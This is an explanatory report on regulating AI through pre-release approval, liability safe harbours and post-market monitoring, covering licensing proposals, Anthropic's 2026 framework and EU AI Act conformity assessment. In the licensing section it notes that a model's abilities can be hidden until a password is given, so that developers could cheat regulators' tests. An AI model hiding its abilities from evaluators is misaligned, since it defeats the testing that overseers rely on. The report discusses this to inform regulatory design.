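# Regulating AI by approval before release, liability safe harbours or monitoring after release

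## Three ways to regulate a risky technology

Governments can set binding safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. Under *approval before release*, nobody may sell or deploy a system until a regulator or an authorised body has certified it. Under a *liability safe harbour*, developers may release a system when they like, and those who meet stated safety conditions get some protection from lawsuits. Under *post-market monitoring*, developers may also release freely, but the state then collects and investigates reports of harm and can order a system off the market. Real laws often mix these designs, so much of the argument is about which one to rely on most.

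All three are hard-power regulation, meaning rules with legal force, such as bans, licences, fines and court judgments. The alternative is soft law, which Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines as programmes that create substantial expectations that the government cannot directly enforce. Typical examples are voluntary guidelines and industry standards, which were the main form of AI governance at first, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules around the world. Enforcement is weak because a company that ignores a guideline risks its reputation and some public criticism, as BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* points out, but usually no legal penalty.

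### One chatbot under each design

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that gives medical advice. A man tells it that his jaw aches and he feels short of breath. The chatbot suggests a painkiller and a night's rest, and he has a heart attack before morning.

Under approval before release, the company had to give a regulator its test results, perhaps including a trial with patients, and persuade the regulator that the chatbot was acceptably safe. If the evidence had left serious doubt, the chatbot would have stayed off the market. After the heart attack, the regulator can suspend the certificate and ask why the tests missed the fault. The statute determines whether the man can also sue and how much the certificate helps the company if he does.

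With a safe harbour, the company could launch whenever it liked. It could also decide whether to follow a published safety standard for medical chatbots and have an outside body check its compliance. No inspector would come if it declined. The decision would matter once the man sued. If the company had met the standard, it would start the case with an advantage, such as a rule that the court must assume it took reasonable care unless he proves otherwise. Otherwise, it would defend itself under the ordinary law.

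Under monitoring, the company can launch at once but must keep watching the product. It must report the heart attack to an authority, which can demand records, look for similar cases, and order a repair or a withdrawal. The authority usually has to show that the chatbot is dangerous before removing it, so the chatbot stays on sale when the evidence is unclear, unlike under approval. The man sues under the ordinary law, perhaps using the authority's findings.

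An AI product may involve more than one company. For example, one firm may train the underlying model, a second adapt it to medicine, and a clinic offer it to patients. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided among them. The developer knows the model's limits and known failures but not how others will use it. The firm that adapts it is often smaller and less skilled, but works closest to where the harm occurs. No firm has all the relevant knowledge, so under any of the designs the legislature has to decide which firm must act, and may have to require the others to share what they know.

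### When the state acts, and why companies comply

Regulators of a risky technology make two separate choices: whether to act before or after harm, and whether to require compliance or reward it. People often confuse the two by treating an early rule as a strict one.

Lawyers call rules that apply before harm *ex ante* and rules that apply afterwards *ex post*. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) write in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that legislators have usually regulated digital technology ex post since the 1990s, making internet services liable once an actual breach of law had occurred but not for failing to anticipate one. They name nuclear technology and human cloning as the exceptions. Self-driving cars are another. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for the vehicles and what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. A government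 can also use both approaches. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021), in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, describe European product law as combining safety rules to keep dangerous goods off the market with liability rules to settle who pays when one gets through.

A regulator can also act after release but before harm. If the chatbot tells a hundred people with jaw pain to go to bed and all of them happen to be fine, a monitoring authority that spots the pattern can act before anyone dies.

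On the second question, approval and monitoring both rely on commands, while the safe harbour relies on a reward. Legal protection is only one possible reward. Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI governance really soft* reports that the Japanese agriculture ministry's contract guidelines are voluntary, but that compliance is a formal condition of some public support. To a farm-technology firm that needs the subsidy, that condition may feel much like an order. The answers to the two questions can also be combined in ways outside the three main designs. A legislature could order testing before release without making firms get permission to launch, or it could lower fines for firms that report their own faults after release.

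### What the injured man has to prove

His lawsuit would be a *tort* claim, a civil action for a wrongful injury that does not depend on a contract. The most common tort claim is for *negligence*, or carelessness. AI developers can already face such claims because, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The man would have to prove that the company owed him this duty, that it failed to meet it, that this failure caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss.

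The *standard of care* determines whether someone has fallen short. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, from Lewis & Clark Law School, defines the default standard as what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in similar circumstances. For a chatbot, people can still dispute whether the company should have tested it on heart attack symptoms as patients really describe them, and whether the chatbot has to match a doctor or only other chatbots. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed comparing an AI system's performance with that of both humans and other algorithms, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents as a middle way between negligence and liability without fault.

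The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a negligence case it falls on the injured person, who must show what went wrong inside an AI system whose records belong to the defendant. Courts can ease this burden in some ways, such as the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under it, a court presumes carelessness if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant must then show adequate care. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should go further and adopt a malfunction doctrine for negligence like the one in product law, where a product's malfunction can itself be evidence of a defect.

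Under *strict liability*, whoever creates a danger, and usually profits from it, pays for the damage however careful they were. Buiten and colleagues give the keeping of animals and the operation of nuclear plants and aircraft as European examples. The victim must still prove the damage and its cause, and legislators often cap the compensation or require insurance. In 1985 the EU made producers strictly liable for defective products. American law is less strict than its reputation. Since an influential restatement of product law appeared in 1998, courts have decided claims about a faulty *design* by weighing risk against usefulness, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as closer to negligence. The chatbot's bad advice would probably count as a design fault, if a court treated the chatbot as a product.

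Two more terms matter for safe harbours. In an *affirmative defence*, the defendant accepts, for the sake of argument, that the accusation is true but gives another reason why they are not liable. According to FindLaw, the defendant must prove that reason. If a statute makes certification an affirmative defence, the company must therefore prove that it met every condition. A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion the court must accept unless the other side disproves it. European legislators have mostly used presumptions to help victims, for example against people who carry out dangerous activities, whereas a safe harbour uses them to help the defendant.

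How much a presumption of reasonable care protects a company depends on how the law is drafted. In US federal civil cases, a presumption normally shifts only the duty to produce some evidence. Once the opponent has produced it, the presumption "bursts", the term used in Florida Justice's guide to the rule, and the duty to persuade the jury stays with the party who had it from the start. A person suing for negligence already has both duties, so on this reading the presumption alone would barely change their formal position. To give the company real protection, the legislature has to add something, such as requiring stronger proof than usual or limiting damages.

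### Standards, audits, certificates and licences

Debates about AI rules use these words loosely. A *standard* is a written description of what a developer should do or achieve, and it need not be specific. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to exact rules, such as an order to test for dangerous abilities by a named procedure. Exact rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and invite box-ticking. Principles adapt better, at the price of leaving developers less sure what will satisfy the regulator. (The *standard of care* is something else, the court's measure of carefulness, though a judge may look to a written standard when applying it.)

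An *audit* here is an outside body's examination of a system or of the developer's safety procedures. Its result may be a long list of faults. A *certificate* is a formal statement that the system or developer meets a given standard. A *licence* is the state's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. So the chatbot company could pass an audit and hold a certificate in a country with no licensing, where the certificate might be useful only in court or in advertising. Meeting a standard already brings a legal advantage in Europe. Buiten and colleagues explain that technical standards for consumer goods are generally not binding there, but the law presumes that a product made to European standards is safe.

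### The precautionary principle

The case for approval draws on the precautionary principle, an older argument about what to do when nobody knows how dangerous something is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two famous versions. Under the weak form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form reverses the burden of proof. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a version of it at the Wingspread conference in 1998, holding that whoever proposes a risky activity should have to prove its safety. The most demanding versions of the strong form allow no release until the evidence shows that harm will not occur.

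Few people object to the weak form. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a truism, useful mainly against interest groups that demand certainty before any rule. He objects that the strong form gives no guidance. Precautions also carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids the precautions too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal, and some substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. Keeping the chatbot off the market would have spared the man with the aching jaw its bad advice, but it might also have kept someone with no doctor nearby from learning that she needed an ambulance.

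Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a narrower version. It applies only to serious threats, and the proponent must show that the risk is acceptable, not that it is zero. A legislature can still count the harm of delay. The law could require the company to prove that the chatbot's benefits outweigh its dangers, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis done by the firm instead of the government. Sachs also argues that putting this burden on firms makes them research their products' risks before harm occurs.

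This answers most of Sunstein's objection. The principle leads to paralysis if *any* possible risk triggers it and acting is about as dangerous as not acting, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations assume neither. His demand that regulators count the risks of holding a product back as well as those of releasing it still stands. In the rest of this report, a *precautionary standard* means the moderate version, in which the developer must first show that a product is acceptably safe, and uncertainty counts against release. Even this version has received little attention in American state politics. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, found that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and seldom considered slowing or refusing its adoption.

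One formal rule for cautious choice, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a safe option is worth 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad case, and a bold one is worth 15 or 5, maximin picks the safe option, because 6 is more than 5. This looks foolish if the good case has a 99% chance, since the bold option is then worth 14.9 on average and the safe one 6.99. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would therefore let caution override a good bet only when all of these hold: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the extra gains matter little, the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. The medical chatbot hardly qualifies, because its error rate is measurable and its benefits matter a good deal. A system that might help someone start a pandemic comes closer, though people who prize its benefits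 would dispute that the extra gains matter little.

### How risks differ

Severity and probability are the obvious properties of a risk, and multiplying them gives the expected loss. Sunstein's example is a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. The expected loss is one death, the same as from a fault that is certain to kill one person, yet many people would pay more to avoid the rare disaster, much as they pay more for insurance than they get back on average. For a new technology, the probability may also be a guess, in which case the expected loss looks precise but has little evidence behind it.

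Reversibility matters because only some harms can be undone. The company can correct the chatbot's answer about jaw pain in an afternoon, but that won't repair the damage to the man's heart. How soon people notice the harm matters too. When a heart attack follows the same night, people can connect it to the advice. If the chatbot had instead encouraged thousands of people to take slightly too much of a painkiller for years, their kidney damage might look like ordinary illness. Asbestos also caused harm slowly, and by the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

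The last property is who bears the risk. A patient who consults a chatbot has at least chosen to do so and may benefit, unlike the victims of an attack planned with an AI system's help. The number of people affected also matters. Sachs supports strong precaution, but thinks lawsuits and informed consent often suit discrete risks that affect relatively few parties.

Supporters of the three designs could accept nearly all of this and still disagree, because they differ over four questions of fact. The first is whether tests before release can find the faults that matter, since approval is worth its delays only if they can. The second is whether the threat of lawsuits makes developers careful. If it does not, protection from lawsuits is a weak reward for safety. The third is whether governments can trust private certifiers to fail a paying client, since approval schemes and safe harbours may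 both depend on certifiers. The fourth is whether anyone can notice the harm a system does and stop it in time once millions of people are using it.

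## The case for requiring approval before release

Most countries require a regulator's approval before a company can sell a new medicine or carry passengers in a new type of airliner. Since 2023, AI researchers, US senators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed a similar rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They argue that some harms from such a model would be too large to compensate, that its developer knows far more about it than outsiders do, and that a company will produce evidence of safety if it cannot sell the model without that evidence.

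### Why give the state a veto

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) opens its detailed plan for licensing AI models with the story of a drug sold in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company had started selling a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug, mainly for children with throat infections. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. A simple test would have shown that it was poisonous, but the law didn't require one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining stock. A year later, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

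If an AI model helped someone make a pathogen that killed millions, no developer could pay the damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Salvador quotes, writes of harms "so large that paying them out would bankrupt the companies responsible". Weil would rather reform liability law than license models, but bankruptcy is a problem for any rule that relies on payment afterwards. Most of the dead would never have used the model, so customers' choices would not restrain the company either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but "capable of killing large numbers of people". He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards.

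The developer also holds most of the evidence. It knows what data the model learned from, which tests the model failed and which faults it decided to accept. A government without a veto has to work out what to ask for, and if it asks for the wrong thing, the product stays on sale. If release requires approval, the developer has to supply the evidence before it can sell the product.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a regulator's veto gives companies "incentives to conduct more testing than they otherwise would", because the regulator will probably want more proof of safety than the companies would have demanded of themselves. A drug company also has reason to behave well, because it earns more from new products than from old ones and will soon need approval for another. Salvador expects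 the same of AI companies, whose models fall behind the frontier within about a year. This incentive could fail if a company thought it was close to immensely valuable AI, since it might then gain more by cheating than it could lose on later applications.

Competition strengthens the case for requiring approval. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. A company that waits while its rivals release may lose customers. A rule that makes them all wait removes much of that disadvantage, at least among companies that the same government can regulate.

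Disclosure rules with heavy fines could also force companies to test their systems and share the results. An approval requirement goes further by letting a regulator block a release when it is unsure whether the system is safe. That power matters a great deal if the first accident could be a catastrophe, but much less if the company can fix the fault after a few complaints. The argument therefore supports requiring approval only for a small class of systems, which is all that most of its supporters propose.

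### What counts as approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments on a product, combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A licence to open a shop doesn't meet this definition because it requires no experiments. A rule that only requires developers to test their models and publish the results doesn't meet it either, because a company could release a model without a licence even if the results were alarming.

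Before the FDA approves a medicine, the company studies the compound's toxicity and dosing in the laboratory, then tests it on people in several phases, which can involve thousands of patients and take up to ten years in all. It sends the results to the FDA, whose reviewers have six to ten months to decide and can inspect the company's sites and data. Since 1962 the company has also had to show that the drug works, so reviewers can weigh its benefits against its side effects. Proposals for AI mostly require only proof of safety, though Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a decision to release a model should also take account of its benefits.

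The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft. It first sets a *certification basis*, a list of everything the manufacturer must prove. The list can be very specific, requiring, for example, that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing and that cabin crew have a way into the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Unusual designs must also meet extra requirements called special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32. The manufacturer then runs tests on the ground and in the air, and FAA pilots fly some of the test flights. The agency can still ground aircraft after approving them, as it did with Boeing's 737-9 MAX in early 2024, pending inspections.

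Supporters of approval point to aviation's safety record. In 2024, Salvador counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. His count leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people after the FAA had certified the aircraft. It also predates the collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67. Pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation also contributed to the low number of deaths, so nobody can tell from the record how much certification achieves by itself.

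### The licensing debate of 2023

US senators considered licensing for frontier models in 2023. In April Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told them that "we need a licensing regime", with guarantees of security before companies deploy models above a certain size and capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing and risk assessments before release at a hearing in May. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework, which Congress did not enact, that would have made licences conditional on programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The licensing body could also have audited applicants.

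The fullest reasoning from that year is in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. They discuss several ways to enforce safety standards. The mildest is voluntary certification, a stricter option is for an authority to punish companies after they break mandatory standards, and the strictest is licensing.

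They would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a chance of large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that rules written too early could lock in the wrong requirements, and that an agency with too few experts could end up serving the companies it regulates. Their support for licensing therefore depended on models becoming more dangerous and on governments learning how to test them.

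### A licensing system, stage by stage

Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, outlined a possible version of such a system. It follows the FAA's procedure and would be run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Review starts when a company reports that it intends to train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. He took the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. No known model had reached it when Salvador wrote. The agency could also require review of a somewhat smaller model with an unusual design.

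Before training, the company applies for a *training authorisation*. The application describes the model, its training data and intended users, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the company's data centres. The company must also predict how the model will score on standard tests at several points during training. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials checks the application and can demand further records. The predictions determine how much protection the company needs, so predicting too high means paying for unnecessary security, while predicting too low risks a forced pause.

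During training, which takes months, the company tests saved copies of the model and compares the scores with its predictions. If the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through and looks likely to improve a great deal, the board may stop the run. Meanwhile, the company and the agency draw up a certification basis like the FAA's and an accompanying plan of experiments. Salvador wants each requirement to have a test that reliably separates a pass from a fail, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a published test for social bias. If the saved copies turn out to be able to browse the internet on their own, the agency could add a special condition that the model obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

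After training, the company runs the experiments, which include trying to make the model misbehave with whatever tools real users would have. The agency gets full access to the model, watches some of the tests and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which ones. These checks are meant to catch cheating, which Carpenter and Ezell count among the dangers of relying on a company's own data. Volkswagen, for example, fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI developer could try something similar, since researchers have shown that a model's abilities can be hidden until it receives a password.

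If the board cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or a better argument. If the board concludes that the model fails, the company can change the model and repeat much of the testing. The company can also ask for a narrower release, for instance to its own staff instead of the public, if the failed requirement would not apply there. A refusal therefore need not be permanent, but the company may not deploy the model in the meantime.

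An approved model receives a *model deployment card*, which lists the conditions of release. Deploying the model outside those conditions is illegal. The company must keep testing the model, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Salvador's plan is much clearer about procedure than about what examiners should look for. He grades twelve obstacles to the plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them. Two of these are central to the system: writing a list of requirements that together would make a model safe enough to release, and proving that a given model meets them. The FAA has thousands of detailed rules for large aircraft, built up over decades of flying, while an AI agency would start with almost none.

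The computing threshold is another serious problem. Training a model with the abilities associated with 10²⁶ FLOP cost over $150 million in 2024. Salvador cites a forecast that the price will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030, as chips and training methods improve. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models that need less computing, while covering many more developers than the agency could handle. He suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower ones. He also worries about delay, because he thinks the American industry's lead is short and even a few months could matter.

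### Where a model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for frontier AI, partly because a model's abilities can change after approval. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model after release, and users can connect it to new tools. Even a new way of phrasing requests can improve performance. Salvador notes that asking models to reason step by step raised the abilities of all sufficiently capable ones without any change to the models. A regulator can respond by approving a particular version for a particular use, as with Salvador's deployment card, and requiring new tests when either changes. Anderljung and colleagues would also repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, to catch improvements that the developer did not make.

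Another objection is that nobody can put reliable numbers on many AI risks. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch have no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, and drug reviewers have a century of records. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with this "world of large samples and well-defined risks", and warn that regulators may assume the worst harm so far is the worst possible.

Regulators could require a structured argument instead of a number. The developer breaks the claim that its model is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, a method already used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. Examiners then have to use judgement, which leaves more room for lobbying and inconsistency. They must also decide how much doubt to accept. If tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues would allow release with careful monitoring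 for perhaps 12 months and limits on who may receive the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They would forbid release if tests showed a severe risk that the developer could not confidently control, such as an assistant able to design and order a pathogen that could cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

Harm from AI can also spread beyond a model's users and be hard to contain. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and inspectors can recall it. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, and a pathogen or computer virus made with the model's help can reach people who never used it. Examiners therefore have to consider harm to outsiders and, because a recall may not work, make protection against theft a condition of approval. They should also test what the model can do with its safeguards removed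 if the developer wants to publish the weights. Anderljung and colleagues would keep weights private until publication looks safe, so that the developer can still withdraw the model. They would also have DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help regardless of which model a criminal used.

Finally, a model can do harm before it goes on sale. Drug trials expose volunteers, in numbers the regulator has approved. By contrast, an AI model may be worth stealing when it is only half-trained, and the company's own staff may start using it the day training ends. Approval at the point of sale would come too late for these dangers, so the regulator would also need some control over development.

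### A licence to develop and a licence to deploy

A licence to develop lets a company train and keep a model, while a licence to deploy lets it offer the finished model to others, much as drug approval lets a company sell a medicine. A company might deserve only the licence to develop if its data centres were secure but the model turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

Anderljung and colleagues think licences to deploy may not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because a model could be stolen, staff could use it, or the company could sell what it invents with the model's help without ever releasing the model. A licence to develop could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. American law already has similar rules. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and flies under restrictions, and most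 people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

In Salvador's plan, the training authorisation is a licence to develop, though he accepts that a government might start with deployment licences and add development licences later. Development licences are harder to justify because the regulator has no model to test when it decides. A regulator that relies on predicted abilities may stop harmless research, including research on safety. But an inspector can check a company's locks, networks and access rules without knowing what the model will be able to do, so a licence limited to security and record-keeping is easier to defend than one based on forecasts.

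Salvador thinks secret training at the frontier would be fairly easy to detect because it takes huge data centres and a lot of money. A company could much more easily hide its own use of a model it had legally trained, and he counts this among the deep problems. His main remedy is to protect and reward employees who report it. For example, a Volkswagen employee defied supervisors' instructions and was the first to tell regulators about the company's emissions devices.

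### Anthropic's proposals of June 2026

Anthropic did not push for licensing in 2023 and 2024. Amodei writes that the company foresaw serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. Its experience with its own safety policy had also made it wary of fixed lists of requirements. He warns that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, for example by requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests.

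Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He believes biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. His evidence is strongest for hacking, and the case for acting on the other dangers still rests partly on forecasts.

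Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, addressed mainly to the US federal government. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, these are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The computing threshold is a tenth of Salvador's, but the financial test exempts hobbyists and small firms even as computing gets cheaper. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

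Covered developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three

Developers would publish summaries of the results, issue a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish its own review. The list is limited to four risks partly in response to Amodei's worry about pointless requirements. The medical chatbot that missed a heart attack would raise none of these risks, so other laws would have to deal with it.

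Anthropic offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, an agency could act when a developer had failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluations, or when the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. It could also act when either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to seek these remedies in court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Developers would also face civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents. These would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, though Anthropic gives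 no percentages. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an announcement with the same title as the essay, describes the blocking power as going beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress.

Anthropic's framework is weaker than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. A new type of airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and the agency could act only if it found a violation. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the framework requires experiments but not a licence. It puts some of the burden on the developer, because a missing or careless evaluation would itself be a violation. But if a competent evaluator completed the work and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous, the agency might have no grounds to intervene, whereas a precautionary standard would block the release. Amodei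 leaves room for stricter rules later, if AI systems come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

Anthropic also had its own interests. The Next Web reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, while Congress negotiated over whether to override state AI laws. Rules that bind its largest rivals equally might put it at little disadvantage against them. These interests are a good reason to read the details closely, but they do not refute the argument. Anthropic also did not ask for legal protection in return. Under its framework, a developer that followed every federal rule would get no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour if someone sued.

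## How the European Union and China check AI before release

The European Union and China both regulate some AI before release, though neither does it quite as the FDA does with medicines. The EU's AI Act will require developers of certain "high-risk" systems to show before sale that the systems meet legal requirements, but most developers will do the checking themselves. In China, a company must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public, and the review mostly concerns the content of the chatbot's answers.

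### Four levels of risk

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules. For example, a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the rest, such as spam filters.

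Existing EU safety law requires an outside check of some products, such as certain medical devices. An AI system can be high-risk because it is one of these products or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a use in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A language model sold for sorting job applications is therefore high-risk, while the same model sold for drafting emails is not.

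A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The maker decides whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons and enters the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

### A CV screener goes through the procedure

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Ranking people by their work history is profiling, so the software is high-risk. Once the rules apply, the company will have to put it through *conformity assessment*, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

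The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the company to start looking during development for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and likely misuse. For example, the software might have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women who took a career break. The company would have to reduce that risk, perhaps by changing the training data, and test the result against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit.

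The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. To check whether the software treats ethnic groups differently, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law strictly protects. The omnibus lets the company use such data if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, but it must restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

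The software must also keep automatic logs, reach a suitable level of accuracy and security, and allow a recruiter to understand and override its rankings. The company writes instructions for employers and sets up a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for things such as design, testing, complaints and who is accountable for what. All the evidence goes into a technical file, which the company keeps for ten years and must give to the authorities if they ask.

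The company then carries out the version of the assessment that the European Union's *Annex VI* calls "internal control". It verifies that its quality management system satisfies the Act, examines its technical file to judge whether the software meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the file. Nobody outside the company takes part, and no official has to read the file before launch.

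If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the result. It adds a digital version of the CE marking found on toys and kettles, and registers the software in a public database. It may then sell the software throughout the EU. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the company planned and documented at the start don't count. This exception allows for software that keeps learning. The company must also monitor the product and report serious incidents after sale.

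Carpenter and Ezell would not call this approval regulation, because no licence depends on the test results. Still, the company must have its evidence ready before selling, and an authority that later finds the file missing or false can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for smaller firms). How careful the company is will depend a good deal on whether it expects an authority to check the file.

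### Which products need an outside body

A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The maker usually chooses and pays it, which creates a conflict of interest. The table shows where the Act requires one.

| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV screeners, exam marking, credit scoring and the other listed uses outside biometrics | The maker |
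| Remote face recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often a notified body |
| General-purpose models | Nobody outside the company |

Biometrics is thus the only listed use that can require assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the maker of a biometric system needs this assessment if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or if none exist. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works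 and whether there are enough notified bodies.

For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing safety assessment. The chatbot that told a man with a heart attack to take a painkiller would probably need assessment by a notified body if its maker sold it for diagnosis, since European law treats such software as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions could give the same bad advice, but it would normally fall outside these rules because its maker did not intend it for medicine.

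The omnibus loosened the product rules. It confirmed that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body if the product's own law allows self-assessment and the manufacturer has applied standards covering all the AI requirements. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main procedure, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

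### Late standards and postponed dates

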